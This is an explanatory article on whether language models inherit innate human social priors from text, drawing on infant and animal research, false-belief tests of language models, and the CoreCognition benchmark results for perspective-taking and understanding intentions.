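# Innate human social priors in language models: what text passes on and what is missing

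## What innate social priors are and how they are tested

Innate social priors are biases and expectations about other beings that an animal has before any relevant experience and that shape what it later learns. Human newborns turn toward faces. Before their first birthday, infants seem to expect people to pursue goals, and to expect someone handing out toys to divide them evenly. Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, start as very large sets of random numbers, with no such priors, and learn mainly from text. The people who wrote that text have these priors, and researchers disagree about to what extent a model picks them up by reading and which ones it misses.

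The word "prior" comes from statistics, where it means the probability a learner gives to a hypothesis before looking at the data. Bayes' rule says how the two combine:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the observation is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that two learners watch a blob cross the floor by itself, and that this is three times as likely if the blob has a goal than if it doesn't. One learner starts with odds of 9 to 1 that the blob has a goal and ends at 27 to 1. The other starts at 1 to 9 and ends at 1 to 3, still thinking the blob probably has no goal. The second learner would need five such observations to reach 27 to 1, while the first needed only one because it started with a better prior.

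Wang, Vasas and colleagues (2025) use "prior" in this sense for both animals and machines, and treat predispositions as priors supplied by evolution. In their experiment, they gave each newly hatched chick an artificial companion of a single colour. The chicks then generalised to other colours asymmetrically, which an unbiased learner would not do.

### What "innate" means

In *Innateness and Contemporary Theories of Cognition*, Cain describes a nativist about some body of knowledge as someone who thinks it is part of the individual's initial state or develops from that state without needing outside input. An empiricist thinks it comes from experience. Cain leaves open what innateness is, arguing that people can sensibly ask what is innate without settling that question, much as they can ask what they know without a theory of knowledge.

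In *What Babies Know*, the Harvard developmental psychologist Elizabeth Spelke (2022) calls a mental system innate if it is present and working the first time an infant has an informative encounter with the things the system is about. Elsewhere the book referred to perceptual encounters, which Spelke (2024), in *Response to commentaries on What Babies Know*, corrected to "informational" ones to allow for learning from text, television or testimony. The correction matters for language models because they learn from text. Someone who has read three books about octopuses is no longer naive when she first sees one. By the same standard, a trained language model's expectations about people are learned, even if they faithfully copy something innate in the people who wrote the text.

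An innate trait can vary with circumstances, and it can appear long after birth. *Origins of Knowledge* (Versace and Vallortigara, 2015) describes how fruit flies' unlearned attraction to the smell of food changes with the strength of the odour and with hunger. Adult teeth grow without learning, but only years after birth. A trait present at birth is also not necessarily innate. Ducklings prefer the calls of their own species as soon as they hatch, but this preference depends on what they heard in the egg, including their own calls.

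### Attention, expectation and drive

Three kinds of social prior are easy to confuse. An *orienting bias* is a tendency to attend to some kind of stimulus, such as a face, without needing to know what it is. A *social expectation* is a prediction about how agents behave, for instance that a person who keeps reaching for the same toy will reach for it again. A *social drive* is a built-in reward or penalty tied to other beings, such as discomfort at another's pain.

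Versace and Vallortigara, who review work on insects and newly hatched birds, distinguish predispositions to orient from assumptions about how the world works. Most of their examples of assumptions are physical, such as that hidden objects continue to exist. The best-known proposal about social assumptions is Spelke's theory of core knowledge, which holds that infants begin with at least six specialised systems, for places, objects, number, the forms of living things, agents and social beings. She distinguishes agents, which act on objects and make things happen, from social beings, which engage with one another, share experiences and form bonds.

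Orienting toward people and having expectations about them do not by themselves create the motivation to engage with them. *From early markers to neuro-developmental mechanisms of autism*, a review, notes that picking out other people is not enough for a child to learn from them without the motivation to join in. *Quantifying latent social motivation and its associations with joint attention and language* instead counts orienting as one part of social motivation, along with enjoying company, seeking it out and maintaining bonds. These parts may well develop together in a healthy baby, but they need not occur together in a machine. A security camera, for example, can turn toward faces without any motivation to interact with people.

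A baby's cry draws attention. Young, Parsons and colleagues (2015), in *Evidence for a Caregiving Instinct*, played infant and adult cries to 25 adults without children while they listened for a tone, and recorded the magnetic fields of their brains. Responses to infant and adult cries diverged within 100 to 200 milliseconds, in regions that deal with sound, emotion and movement. Young and colleagues suggest a universal "caregiving instinct". This goes beyond what the data show, because the infant cries were also higher in pitch and came in longer bursts, and adults without children have still had decades to hear other people's babies cry.

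The listener also draws a rough meaning from the cry. *Infant cries convey both stable and dynamic information about age and identity*, which followed 24 infants over several months, found very little acoustic difference between cries of hunger, isolation and discomfort. A listener can judge roughly how distressed the baby is, but has to guess the cause. Even the degree of distress can be hard to judge. In a listening experiment summarized in the University of Connecticut's *Can Adults Tell When a Baby is Crying in Pain?*, adults with no caregiving experience correctly told pain from discomfort 53.4% of the time, no better than chance.

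In *Nonlinear acoustic phenomena tune the adults' facial thermal response to baby cries*, Lego, Cornec and colleagues (2025) used a thermal camera to measure the facial temperature of 41 non-parents while they heard cries recorded at bath time or during a vaccination. Pain makes a cry rougher because the vocal folds vibrate chaotically. The rougher the cry, the more closely the listener's facial temperature tracked the cry's loudness, in both men and women. Together with the 53.4% result, this hints that people can react physically to pain in a cry even when they cannot reliably identify it, although the two results come from separate experiments.

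A warm facial expression doesn't necessarily show a wish to help. Young and colleagues list several motives that a baby's cry might trigger, including ending an unpleasant noise and relieving someone else's distress. Putting in earplugs would satisfy the first motive but not the second, which is about the baby. The same doubt applies to newborns, who start crying sooner when they hear another newborn cry than when they hear white noise. Researchers long considered this a primitive form of empathy, but *Lifespan differences in emotional contagion while watching emotion-eliciting videos* reports that some now question that interpretation.

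A model could have any one of these capacities without the rest. A text-trained model can explain what a cry means and how to respond to it without having any mechanism that directs its attention to the sound, or any internal penalty that grows while the crying continues. A baby monitor, conversely, detects the cry without understanding it. Each capacity therefore needs its own test, because evidence that a model *recognises* distress is only weak evidence that anything in the model works to reduce it.

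### How researchers test infants and animals

Infants cannot answer questions, so researchers measure what they look at and reach for. In *preferential looking*, the experimenter shows two pictures and times the infant's gaze at each. A reliable difference shows that the infant can tell the pictures apart and that one holds attention better, but not why. Spelke reports that newborns look longer at a face whose eyes are directed at them, and that the direct gaze of a sheep or a bird attracts them just as much as a person's. This looks like an orienting bias, and it isn't evidence that newborns have any idea of what a person is.

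The *violation of expectation* method infers predictions from looking time. The experimenter shows one event that fits an expectation and one that breaks it, and interprets longer looking at the second as a sign of surprise. Margoni, Surian and Baillargeon (2024) review more than 35 years of this work in *The Violation-of-Expectation Paradigm*. Baillargeon helped to start it, and they say their review is not neutral. In a classic 1998 experiment by Amanda Woodward, infants of five to nine months watched a person reach repeatedly for one of two toys. After the toys swapped places, infants looked longer when the person reached for the other toy, as if they had expected her to stick to her preference.

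To test whether the infants had merely noticed a new toy in the hand, later experimenters left the second toy out of the opening phase or hid it from the person reaching. Her reaching then revealed no preference, and infants looked equally long at both outcomes. Studies of fairness use the same logic. Nine-month-olds looked longer when a woman gave two items to one puppet and none to the other than when she gave one to each. The difference vanished when the puppets neither moved nor talked, and also when the woman only lifted covers off items that were already there. The second result suggests that the infants had expectations about how she would share out the items, not about how much each puppet ought to own.

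Margoni and colleagues stress that a positive result means little without controls like these. Null results are also hard to interpret. In one study, girls of four and a half months noticed when an object appeared to roll through an obstacle and boys did not, apparently because boys' depth perception matures later. With a clearer layout, both sexes noticed at two and a half months. The most serious limit for questions about innateness is that the method suits children from about two months to three years old. It can show that a nine-month-old expects fair treatment, but not whether that expectation is innate or learned from nine months of contact with people.

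In *manual choice* studies, an infant watches one character help another and can then reach for one of the characters. Infants often reach for the helper. Kiley Hamlin, who has run many of these studies, argues that infants infer helpful intentions. Spelke gives two other explanations for the preference, and the reach alone doesn't show which is right. The infant may see the helper as more competent because it finally gets the job done, or may find it more interesting because it deals with both objects and characters.

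Researchers test chicks to find out which social preferences exist before any visual experience. *The Evolution of Social Orienting* (Rosa Salva, Farroni and colleagues, 2011) notes a common criticism of newborn studies, that most of the babies have already spent several hours looking at the world. Researchers may not keep babies in the dark to prevent this. *When shapes are more than shapes* explains that they can keep a chick in complete darkness from hatching until the test, when it can walk toward whatever it prefers. Rats and mice are less suitable because darkness disrupts the growth of their visual cortex. The chick tests mostly reveal what *Unlearned visual preferences for the head region in domestic chicks* calls early social predispositions, which are unlearned tendencies to approach or attend to features typical of living creatures.

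Dark-rearing removes sight but leaves other experience in place, such as sounds heard in the egg. Critics of Spelke hold that every kind of stimulation should count as potentially crucial until someone has ruled it out. She replies that no experiment could meet that standard, because some stimulation, such as the heartbeat, can't be removed without killing the animal. She thinks researchers should instead test the rival explanations that are reasonable given what they know. She seems right. Still, experiments on chicks can show only that a brain can come with a bias toward faces, and it takes a further inference to conclude that human brains do.

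### How a language model is made and tested

A language model is a neural network, a long chain of arithmetic whose results depend on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Engineers first set the weights at random, so the model initially produces gibberish. The network's layout favours some kinds of pattern over others, but nothing in it concerns faces, agents or fairness.

The next stage is *pretraining*, in which a program feeds the model text from a very large collection. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (usually a word or part of one), and the program adjusts the weights slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Over trillions of tokens, this lowers the model's average *surprisal*. The surprisal of a token is −log₂ *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave it, so a token given a probability of 1/2 has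 a surprisal of one bit, and a token given 1/64 has a surprisal of six. Pretraining produces a *base model*, which continues text and does little else. Given a question, it may well continue with more questions instead of an answer.

*Post-training* turns the base model into an assistant or agent by training it further on example conversations, ratings of its answers and rewards for completing tasks. Comparing a base model with its post-trained version helps locate the source of a behaviour. A preference for equal shares that already appears in the base model came from pretraining. If it appears only after post-training, the raters may have introduced it, or post-training may have brought out something the base model had learned but seldom displayed.

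Researchers test trained language models mostly by their behaviour. They can describe Woodward's reaching scene in words and ask what the person will do next. They can also compare the surprisal of two endings, which adapts the violation-of-expectation method by measuring surprisal instead of looking time. Computer scientists have borrowed the infant method more directly for physical events, showing AI systems possible and impossible scenes, and Margoni and colleagues describe the results up to their review as mixed. Unlike infants, language models have been trained on text that includes the classic experiments and their results, so a model may answer correctly by recalling the journal article. Changing the names and the toys only partly solves this problem.

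In *probing*, a researcher records the model's internal activity as it processes many sentences and trains a simple classifier to recover some property from that activity, such as whether the thing a sentence is about is alive. Success shows that the information is present but not that the model uses it, so a careful researcher also alters the activity and checks whether the output changes to match.

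Tests of faces and gaze need a model that takes images. A text-only model receives only tokens, so it has no image of a face or eyes to orient to. By the time it receives the sentence "she glanced at the cup", a human writer has already found the eyes, followed their direction and judged the glance worth mentioning. Vision-language models, which also take images or video, can take these tests, but they have usually already trained on huge numbers of captioned photographs, unlike a chick kept in the dark until it is tested.

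### Three positions

One view is that text passes the priors on to models, because a model that predicts human writing well has to learn much of what the writers expect of one another. Another is that models lack the early concepts of agents and social beings that infants build on, and have instead learned patterns in descriptions of people. A third is that models may understand people well enough but lack the social drives, so nothing built into them makes them averse to another's pain.

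## The case that text passes social priors on

The case for this view starts from pretraining, in which a model learns to predict words that depend partly on what their writers expect of one another. If a regularity in social life changes which words people write, learning it will help the model predict those words, even if no writer meant to teach it.

### How prediction can teach an expectation

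In a story, a girl might keep five of six biscuits and give her brother one, and the next sentence might begin "He was". Early in training, a model might give "angry" a probability of 0.1 (the numbers are invented). If the next word is "angry", the surprisal, also called the loss, is 3.32 bits. Once the model has learned how such stories usually continue, it might give "angry" a probability of 0.6, which reduces the loss to 0.74 bits.

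The higher probability has a cost, because it comes out of the probability of other words, and sometimes the brother is merely hungry. What matters is the average over many stories. Suppose that one sharing story in six has an unfair split, and that "angry" comes next in 60% of those and never after a fair split. A model that cannot tell fair from unfair does best by giving "angry" a probability of 0.1 every time. Counting only whether the next word is "angry" or something else, its average loss is

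0.1 × 3.32 + 0.9 × 0.15 ≈ 0.47 bits per story

A model that can tell fair splits from unfair ones gives "angry" a probability of 0.6 after an unfair split and 0 after a fair one. Its average loss is 0.97 bits after an unfair split and 0 after a fair one, or about 0.16 bits per story. That is 0.31 bits less than the loss of a model that can't tell them apart, and this saving is the information that the fairness of the split carries about the next word. A model can get all of it only by responding to whether the split was fair.

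A model could make some of these predictions with a simpler rule, such as reacting to the phrase "only one". But unfairness turns up in stories about wages, wills, housework and turns on the swing, and one general feature covers more of these than a long list of phrases. Training is not guaranteed to find the general feature, but it does seem to find some features of this kind, since researchers have found internal representations of emotions and circuits that track animacy in trained models. A model may never learn a regularity that affects few words, or that appears in one document in a million, because learning it would improve its predictions so little.

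An expectation learned this way is in place before a conversation begins. If a user mentions a will that leaves everything to one of three sons, the model already predicts a quarrel, as a person would. This is a statistical prior about what people will do, but nothing in the calculation makes the model care whether a division is fair.

### Learning about sight and other minds without seeing

Empiricist philosophers such as Locke and Hume concluded that blind and sighted people must have very different concepts. Early educational psychologists dismissed blind people's words for colour and light as "verbalisms" because they thought the words could mean nothing to them. In *There's more to "sparkle" than meets the eye*, Bedny, Koster-Hale and colleagues (2019) describe a counterexample from the 1980s. When a blind four-year-old called Kelly was asked to stop her mother from seeing an object,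 she hid it in her pocket.

In one study, 25 adults blind from birth and 22 sighted adults each rated how similar 2,041 pairs of verbs were in meaning. On verbs of seeing and of giving off light, the two groups' ratings were indistinguishable. Blind people separated peeking from staring and blazing from glowing, as sighted people did. Blind people's knowledge of colour varies more from person to person. In earlier studies, some blind adults arranged the colours in the usual wheel, while others made judgements far from the typical pattern.

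Some of this knowledge is social, since it concerns what another person can learn by looking. In *Contribution of first-person sensory experience to thinking about seeing*, 18 blind and 18 sighted people heard about an observer looking at someone from near or far, briefly or at length, and judged what the observer would learn. Both groups expected a closer or longer look to reveal more, and both thought hair was easier to make out than eye colour. The blind participants' judgements about vision varied more than the sighted participants' did.

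In *Growing up blind does not change the neural bases*, Bedny, Pascual-Leone and Saxe (2009) found that blind adults also have a typical brain network for theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe, want and feel. They attribute this to innate factors along with experience at an abstract level. This weakens the result as evidence for the role of language, because an innate network would explain it equally well. MIT News reported it as an open question whether the organisation of these regions is genetic or depends on experience such as language.

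Studies of children separate the two explanations a little better. They often use the *false belief task*, in which a character puts an object somewhere and someone else moves it while she is away. A child passes by expecting her to look where she left it. Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Theory of Mind Development in Children With Congenital Visual Impairment*, gave such tasks to 116 children aged seven to ten. The totally blind children scored below the sighted ones, by an amount that depended on verbal ability. *Pragmatic Abilities in Children with Congenital Visual Impairment* found instead that visually impaired children develop an effective theory of mind, perhaps by relying more on language. Its sample contained many older children, so it may have missed an early delay. The two findings would be consistent if blind children are delayed at first and catch up partly through talk.

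Language has features that could teach a child about belief. "Mary thought that Fred went to the movies" can be true even if Fred stayed at home, so anyone who masters such sentences has some practice at separating what a person thinks from what is true. *Do Large Language Models know what humans know?* (Trott, Jones and colleagues, 2022) lists this kind of grammar, verbs such as "know" and "believe", and the structure of conversation among the proposed sources of our understanding of belief.

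Some human evidence comes from Nicaragua, where deaf children created a new sign language after schools for them opened in the late 1970s. Jennie Pyers and Ann Senghas (2009) compared signers who had learned the language in its earliest years, when it had few signs for thinking and knowing, with younger signers who had learned a richer version. Although the older signers were adults, they did worse on a false belief task that needed little language. About two years later, they were using more signs for mental states and did better on the task. They had also spent those two years with other signers, so vocabulary may not have been the only cause.

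None of these people learned from language alone. Kelly had a mother who talked to her, held her and took things from her hands, and if infants begin with systems for understanding agents and social beings, Kelly had those too. The evidence shows that language can make up for a missing sense, and perhaps that people understand beliefs less well without language. No study of humans can test whether language would be enough for a learner that starts with no social abilities.

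### Language and the idea of a social agent

Spelke is a nativist about much of infant knowledge, but she gives language a large part in later development. In *Précis of What Babies Know*, Spelke (2024) writes that core knowledge supports language learning and the growth of new concepts that span its separate domains. She thinks "social agent" is one of these concepts, because it joins her separate systems for agents and for social beings. Handing someone a toy involves both, but on her account infants cannot combine the two until around ten months, when they learn to do so by working out what the people who talk to them mean.

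If she is right, even a basic idea about people comes partly through language, which lends some support to the view that text transmits such ideas. Critics have replied that infants seem to understand interactions of this kind too early for language to be the source. Some studies find that infants expect fair sharing at four months, which would require them to follow a resource as it passes from one individual to another. By six months, infants begin to reach for helpful characters. The critics suggest that younger infants sometimes fail because so much happens in a helping scene that they settle on a simpler interpretation. Adults, who certainly have the concept, also tend to see taking something from an unresponsive person as merely picking it up.

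Two of their other objections bear more directly on text. One is that descriptions of social events often leave out the relation that explains them. "Anna gave Sean the book" doesn't reveal whether Anna was returning a favour, paying a debt or obeying an order. This is a serious problem for an infant who hears the sentence once. A language model has much more evidence about the relation, because it also trains on what authors wrote before and after millions of such sentences, including the thanks, the resentment and the favours returned. The other objection is that if people get the concept from speakers who already have it, it is unclear how the first speakers acquired it. This problem doesn't arise for models, because everyone who wrote their training text already had the concept.

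However, Spelke's account supports the transmission view less than it seems to, because the infants she describes use language to combine two systems they already have. A model starts with neither, so text would have to supply both systems as well as the means of combining them.

### Testing text as a source of belief tracking

Language models let researchers test what text can teach a learner that starts with no concept of an agent. Trott, Jones and colleagues tested a version of GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, that had been tuned to follow instructions. They wrote 12 new false belief stories with 16 variants each, so that GPT-3 could not have seen them in training. In one story, Sean puts a book in a box and Anna moves it to a basket, either while he watches or while he is out of the room. The passage ends "Sean thinks the book is in the" or "Sean goes to get the book from the", and the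 researchers compared the probabilities GPT-3 assigned to "box" and "basket".

GPT-3 favoured the right word in 74.5% of passages, against 82.7% for people. The human figure covers only 613 of the 1,156 people recruited online. Trott and colleagues excluded the rest, mostly because they couldn't say where the object had been. Before any exclusions, people scored 55.8%. Adding whether the character had seen the object being moved to GPT-3's probabilities considerably improved the prediction of people's answers, so people were responding to something that GPT-3 had captured only in part.

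A base version of GPT-3 scored 60.4% when it had to produce the word itself, while the tuned version scored 73.4%, so much of the ability might have come from post-training. In a follow-up, *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026) ran the same passages through 41 models with public weights. The best score was again 74.5%, and the models that reached it included a base model, OLMo 2 13B. Pretraining on text can therefore produce this much belief tracking without post-training.

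Only 14 of the 41 models responded reliably to what the character knew, and the average score was 56.4%, not far above chance. Accuracy rose by about eight percentage points for every tenfold increase in a model's size. The largest models in the main comparison had about 32 billion parameters (weights), and the researchers left out the leading closed models, which they think would plausibly do better. Because the models tested were fairly small, their shortfall from human accuracy is weak evidence about the limits of what models can learn from text.

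The follow-up found a bias that text passes on. Both people and models were more likely to attribute a false belief to John when the sentence said that he "thinks" the book is somewhere than when it said where he looks for it. People tend to write "John thinks" when there is some doubt about whether John is right, and a model trained to predict text can learn this pattern. The size of the effect in people was almost exactly in the middle of the range for models. The main effect, of whether John saw the book move, was much larger in people than in any model. Trott and colleagues suggest that the verb effect is a convention of language, whereas following what John saw requires building a picture of the scene.

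Models also need far more text than children do. GPT-3 trained on over 200 billion words, roughly 2,000 times what a ten-year-old has heard. This counts against the idea that language exposure fully explains how children come to understand belief. It is a weaker objection to the claim that text passes social priors on to models, because models do get the extra text.

A more damaging objection is that models may have learned how these stories usually end. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes a test by the psychologist Tomer Ullman. In the usual story, a woman finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and wrongly believes it contains chocolate. Ullman made the bag transparent, so that she could see the popcorn. GPT-3.5 passed the original test, but in the new version it often still answered that she believed the bag contained chocolate. GPT-3.5 is several generations old,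 but tests should still require a model to get both versions right, because a model relying on a learned storyline would give the same answer to both.

### What people leave out of text

People write about belief constantly, but other parts of social knowledge may come through less well. Ratings of single words give an idea of which parts. In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) had four models rate about 4,400 words on scales that people had already used. Some scales measured how pleasant or exciting a thing is, and others measured how much people experience it through each sense or through actions of body parts such as the hand, mouth and leg. Two of the models, GPT-3.5 and PaLM, were trained on text alone.

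GPT-3.5's ratings of pleasantness correlated with people's at 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement. Xu and colleagues then checked whether a model agreed with an individual person as well as two people agree with each other. They found no sign of a shortfall in 16 of 28 comparisons on the general scales, compared with 4 of 24 on the sensory scales and 2 of 20 on the scales for bodily action. Models also trained on images did better on visual features, but they were newer and differed in other ways too. Text therefore passed on how people feel about things better than what they do with their bodies.

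Xu and colleagues suggest that the result on bodily action may be poor because people need a body to learn about it, or because they don't write about it much. The second explanation is an instance of *reporting bias*, the tendency to leave out what everyone perceives or takes for granted. Bedny and colleagues note that people asked about zebras are more likely to mention stripes than mouths.

Reporting bias can make it especially hard for text to pass on innate priors, because people have less reason to state an expectation the more widely it is shared. For example, few novels mention that people look at each other's faces when they talk.

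Writers do mention exceptions to usual behaviour. "He answered without looking up" is worth writing only because people usually do look up, and a model predicts the offended reply better if it treats his behaviour as rude. Reporting bias also distorts how often a subject comes up more than what comes next once it has. Zebras' mouths may be a rare topic, but "mouth" is still a very likely word after "the zebra opened its". Language may also carry more sensory information than it seems to. *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations* (Ciaccio and Rinaldi, 2025) examines how deeply sensory experience is already embedded in language.

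This reply works for anything that leaves a trace in wording, but not for things that almost never do, such as how many milliseconds a polite glance lasts. Some evidence suggests that bodily knowledge is missing because people seldom write it down, not because words can't convey it. *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* cites a study in which further training on some of the human ratings, which are also text, substantially improved models' ratings of sensory and bodily features. However, the models may have learned little more than how raters use the scale.

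A prior should also affect a model's answers unprompted, and a model can have social knowledge without using it that way. *The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) asked 21 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, what came to mind when they were given abstract words such as "justice". Compared with people, the models listed more word associations and fewer emotions and inner states. Across words, their pattern of answers correlated with the human pattern at 0.38 at most, while two groups of people would correlate at about 0.97. Larger models were not reliably closer to people. When asked directly to rate the words' sensory, emotional and social content, the models came much closer to people. They had evidently learned from text that justice is connected with feelings, but they were less likely than people to mention feelings unprompted.

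Alison Gopnik, a developmental psychologist at Berkeley, regards language models as a cultural technology, like writing, print and libraries, which lets people draw on what others have already worked out. *Transmission Versus Truth, Imitation Versus Innovation* (2023), by Eunice Yiu, Eliza Kosoy and Gopnik, contrasts this kind of imitation with what children do when they explore the world and test their guesses against it. On this view, a model has human social expectations because such a technology passes on what people know. But the model inherits people's account of social life, including its mistakes and omissions, and has no independent way of checking it. Its expectations should therefore be most reliable in situations that many people have described, and least reliable in those that nobody has written about.

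## The case that models lack infants' core knowledge

Infants learn about objects and people before they can understand a sentence, whereas language models learn mostly from sentences. Luo, Li and Deng (2025), in *The Philosophical Foundations of Growing AI Like a Child*, think this helps explain why models fail at some things that people find trivial. They argue that models have acquired complex skills without the simple ones that humans build them on.

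### The argument

Luo and colleagues set out to explain two weaknesses of models. One is that a model may solve a hard problem and then fail when a small detail changes. The other is Moravec's paradox, the roboticist Hans Moravec's 1988 observation that tasks that are easy for people are often hard for machines, and vice versa. For example, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, the best model on one test read analogue clocks correctly 50.1% of the time, compared with 90.1% for people.

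They trace both weaknesses to the order of learning. A child finds out that hidden objects still exist long before studying physics, and that other people see things differently before reasoning about their plans. If the later skills depend on the earlier ones, a learner who skipped the earlier ones will do well on familiar problems and badly on altered ones. (Clock reading fits this poorly, since children learn it at school.)

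Luo and colleagues doubt that making models bigger will fill the gap, because greater size corresponds to only one part of growing up. The psychologist Jean Piaget and the philosopher Jerry Fodor both explained children's progress partly by a general increase in their power to represent things, and a larger network gains something similar. But children apply that power to a basic understanding they already have. Much of the argument depends on this comparison with children, and they admit that it may fail if intelligence can arise in a very different way.

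They consider three reasons why models might lack core knowledge:

- **Models have no built-in faculties for it.** Luo and colleagues answer that human core knowledge may be learned very early instead of being innate. Even if it is innate in people, another system might still learn it from data.
- **The knowledge is there but hard to retrieve.** Facts about a particular battle come from a recognisable set of documents. The fact that things keep their size as they move away is implicit almost everywhere and spelled out almost nowhere.
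- **Training has no order.** A model meets advanced physics and nursery rhymes at the same time, so it never builds the first layer before the second.

None of these means that the present architecture cannot acquire core knowledge. Their position is less nativist than Spelke's because they think the right experience could supply what is missing.

### The CoreCognition benchmark

The main evidence comes from CoreCognition, a set of 1,503 questions about images and videos. Li, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Core Knowledge Deficits in Multi-Modal Language Models*, a group that includes Luo and Deng, wrote it to test 12 abilities, which they sorted by Piaget's stages of development:

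- **Sensorimotor (birth to about two):** where one object ends and another begins, the continuity of objects, their permanence when out of sight, spatial layout, and perceptual constancy (knowing that a ball doesn't shrink as it rolls away).
- **Concrete operational (from about seven):** intuitive physics, perspective-taking, conservation (knowing that pouring water into a wider glass doesn't change the amount), and hierarchical relations (all roses are flowers, but not all flowers are roses).
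- **Formal operational (from about 11 or 12):** understanding intentions, mechanical reasoning and tool use.

Piaget's remaining stage, between the first two of these, has no questions of its own. For each ability, annotators adapted classic experiments into five to ten templates and made many versions of each. In one template, someone hides a ball under a cup, shuffles the cups and asks where the ball is. The researchers repeated each question with the answer options in different positions, so that a model could not gain by favouring the first option.

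The study tested 230 models, from one billion to 110 billion parameters, with 11 different prompts, and kept the 219 whose answers could be reliably interpreted. The newest models dated from early 2025. People averaged 87.0%, compared with 74.9% for OpenAI's reasoning model o1 and 69.3% for GPT-4o. GPT-4o scored 52.9% on object permanence, where people scored 88.1%, but it scored higher than people on tool use (96.9% to 91.9%). Across models, scores were higher on the last stage than on the earlier ones. There were exceptions, such as GPT-4o slightly outscoring people on finding the boundaries of objects.

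Larger models did better on the advanced abilities, but size helped significantly less on seven of the nine earlier ones, and larger models did worse on perspective-taking. Training models to reason step by step gave no clear overall benefit.

Accuracy rose by more than 6% when Li and colleagues put a short description of the relevant concept before the question, which helped more than their other prompts. This suggests that some of the knowledge is present but hard to retrieve, so a wrong answer does not prove that a model lacks the concept.

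Li and colleagues also found that, for most of the 12 abilities, models that scored higher tended to do better on other benchmarks. They take this as evidence that core knowledge matters. Scores on permanence, continuity and spatial layout, however, correlated only weakly with scores on the later abilities, which they take as evidence that models lack the foundations. These two interpretations are in tension, because if a model can do well on the later abilities whatever its score on permanence, those abilities may not need permanence, at least in models.

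### Testing for shortcuts

To test whether models relied on resemblances to their training data, Li and colleagues paired 45 of the questions with altered versions that had the opposite answer. One photograph shows a bridge of constant width that runs out to sea and seems to narrow with distance. In the altered photograph, the bridge actually narrows.

A model that understands perspective should get both right. One that has only learned that receding bridges look narrower than they are will pass the first and fail the second. GPT-4o did this, explaining the narrowing of the altered bridge as an illusion created by converging lines. GPT-3.5 failed in the same way on Ullman's transparent popcorn bag.

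Most models scored above chance on both the original and altered versions but below people, and almost none did equally well on the two. Some models, including large, capable ones as well as small ones, did well on the originals but worse than chance on the altered versions. The test averages fewer than four pairs per ability, so it is stronger evidence that models use shortcuts than that they lack any particular ability.

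### What others see and what others want

Only two of the 12 abilities in CoreCognition concern other people. They are perspective-taking (working out what someone else sees) and understanding intentions (working out what someone else wants). None of the 12 involves faces, helping, fairness or social bonds, so CoreCognition covers little of what Spelke calls the system for social beings.

In October 2025, Cai, Wang and colleagues ran the benchmark again with newer models in *Holistic Evaluation of Multimodal LLMs on Spatial Intelligence*. The table uses their percentages for guessing and for three sizes of GPT-5, and the other percentages come from Li and colleagues. Scores from the two groups are only roughly comparable. Their overall scores differ by less than a point for the open model Qwen2.5-VL 72B, but by more than three points for InternVL3 78B, another open model.

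| | Perspective-taking | Understanding intentions | All 12 abilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 92.0 | 82.0 | 87.0 |
| Guessing | 40.1 | 26.7 | 37.7 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 34.8 | 73.8 | 61.4 |
| GPT-4o | 43.1 | 85.2 | 69.3 |
| o1 | 55.2 | 87.5 | 74.9 |
| GPT-5 nano | 47.3 | 63.4 | 67.9 |
| GPT-5 mini | 61.2 | 78.2 | 77.8 |
| GPT-5 | 80.0 | 85.2 | 84.4 |

Guessing earns more on perspective-taking because its questions have fewer options. Li and colleagues' main chart allows for this by dividing each score by the score for guessing, but that creates a new distortion. With the guessing rates in the table, a perfect score would come to 2.5 on perspective-taking and 3.7 on intentions. Cai and colleagues use a better correction:

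adjusted score = (accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance)

This gives 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect score. On perspective-taking, GPT-4o scores about 0.05 and people score 0.87. On intentions, GPT-4o scores about 0.80 and people score 0.75. The contrast is therefore real, since GPT-4o was close to guessing about what others see but about as good as people at telling what they want.

*Visuospatial Perspective Taking in Multimodal Language Models* (Prunty, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) looks more closely at how OpenAI's older models fail. The models were shown pictures of a person seen from above, with a symbol on the floor, such as a 6, which looks like a 9 from the opposite side. When the person faced roughly the same way as the viewer, GPT-4o mini correctly named what the person saw 82% of the time. When the person faced roughly the opposite way, it did so only 7% of the time, apparently because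 it named the symbol as it appeared in the picture. The reasoning models o3 and o4-mini did best when the two views were aligned or opposite, and worse in between. This looks more like a rule for flipping the picture than an ability to work out the view from any angle.

### Is the order of abilities right?

Li and colleagues' claim depends on which abilities count as early. They place understanding intentions in the last stage because, they say, children fully grasp other people's intentions at around 12. But their own example is seeing someone reach for a cup and realising that she wants a drink. Woodward's experiment suggests that infants under ten months already expect a reach to have a goal, and *BabyVision* (2026), another benchmark inspired by infant research, counts agents among the innate core systems. Luo and colleagues themselves cite evidence that, at about three, children can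 work out how a thing looks to someone else.

If so, the social results suggest the opposite. GPT-4o did well on something infants seem to grasp in a simple form, but badly on something children master at age three.

Luo and colleagues concede that most theorists, including many who build on Piaget, have given up distinct stages, but reply that their argument needs only a rough progression from simple to complex. That is a fair defence of their claim about objects, since infants track hidden objects years before they can reason about gears. It doesn't support their claim about people, because the order in which social understanding develops is disputed. The questions are also deliberately harder than the children's experiments they are based on, so a model can fail them and still have a toddler's knowledge.

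### Newer models

GPT-5 came within three points of people overall. It was 12 points behind on perspective-taking and 18 behind on object permanence, but slightly ahead on intentions. Perspective-taking also improved steadily from the smallest version of GPT-5 to the largest, contrary to the earlier finding that it declines with size. It did not improve with size in the open Qwen2.5-VL family, which scored 31%, 29% and 28% at 3, 7 and 72 billion parameters. Size alone therefore doesn't explain how well models take perspectives, and differences in training probably matter a lot.

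The improvement did not carry over to every test. Cai and colleagues found that GPT-5 scored 45% on the perspective questions of another benchmark, STARE, where people scored 98% and guessing would score 25%.

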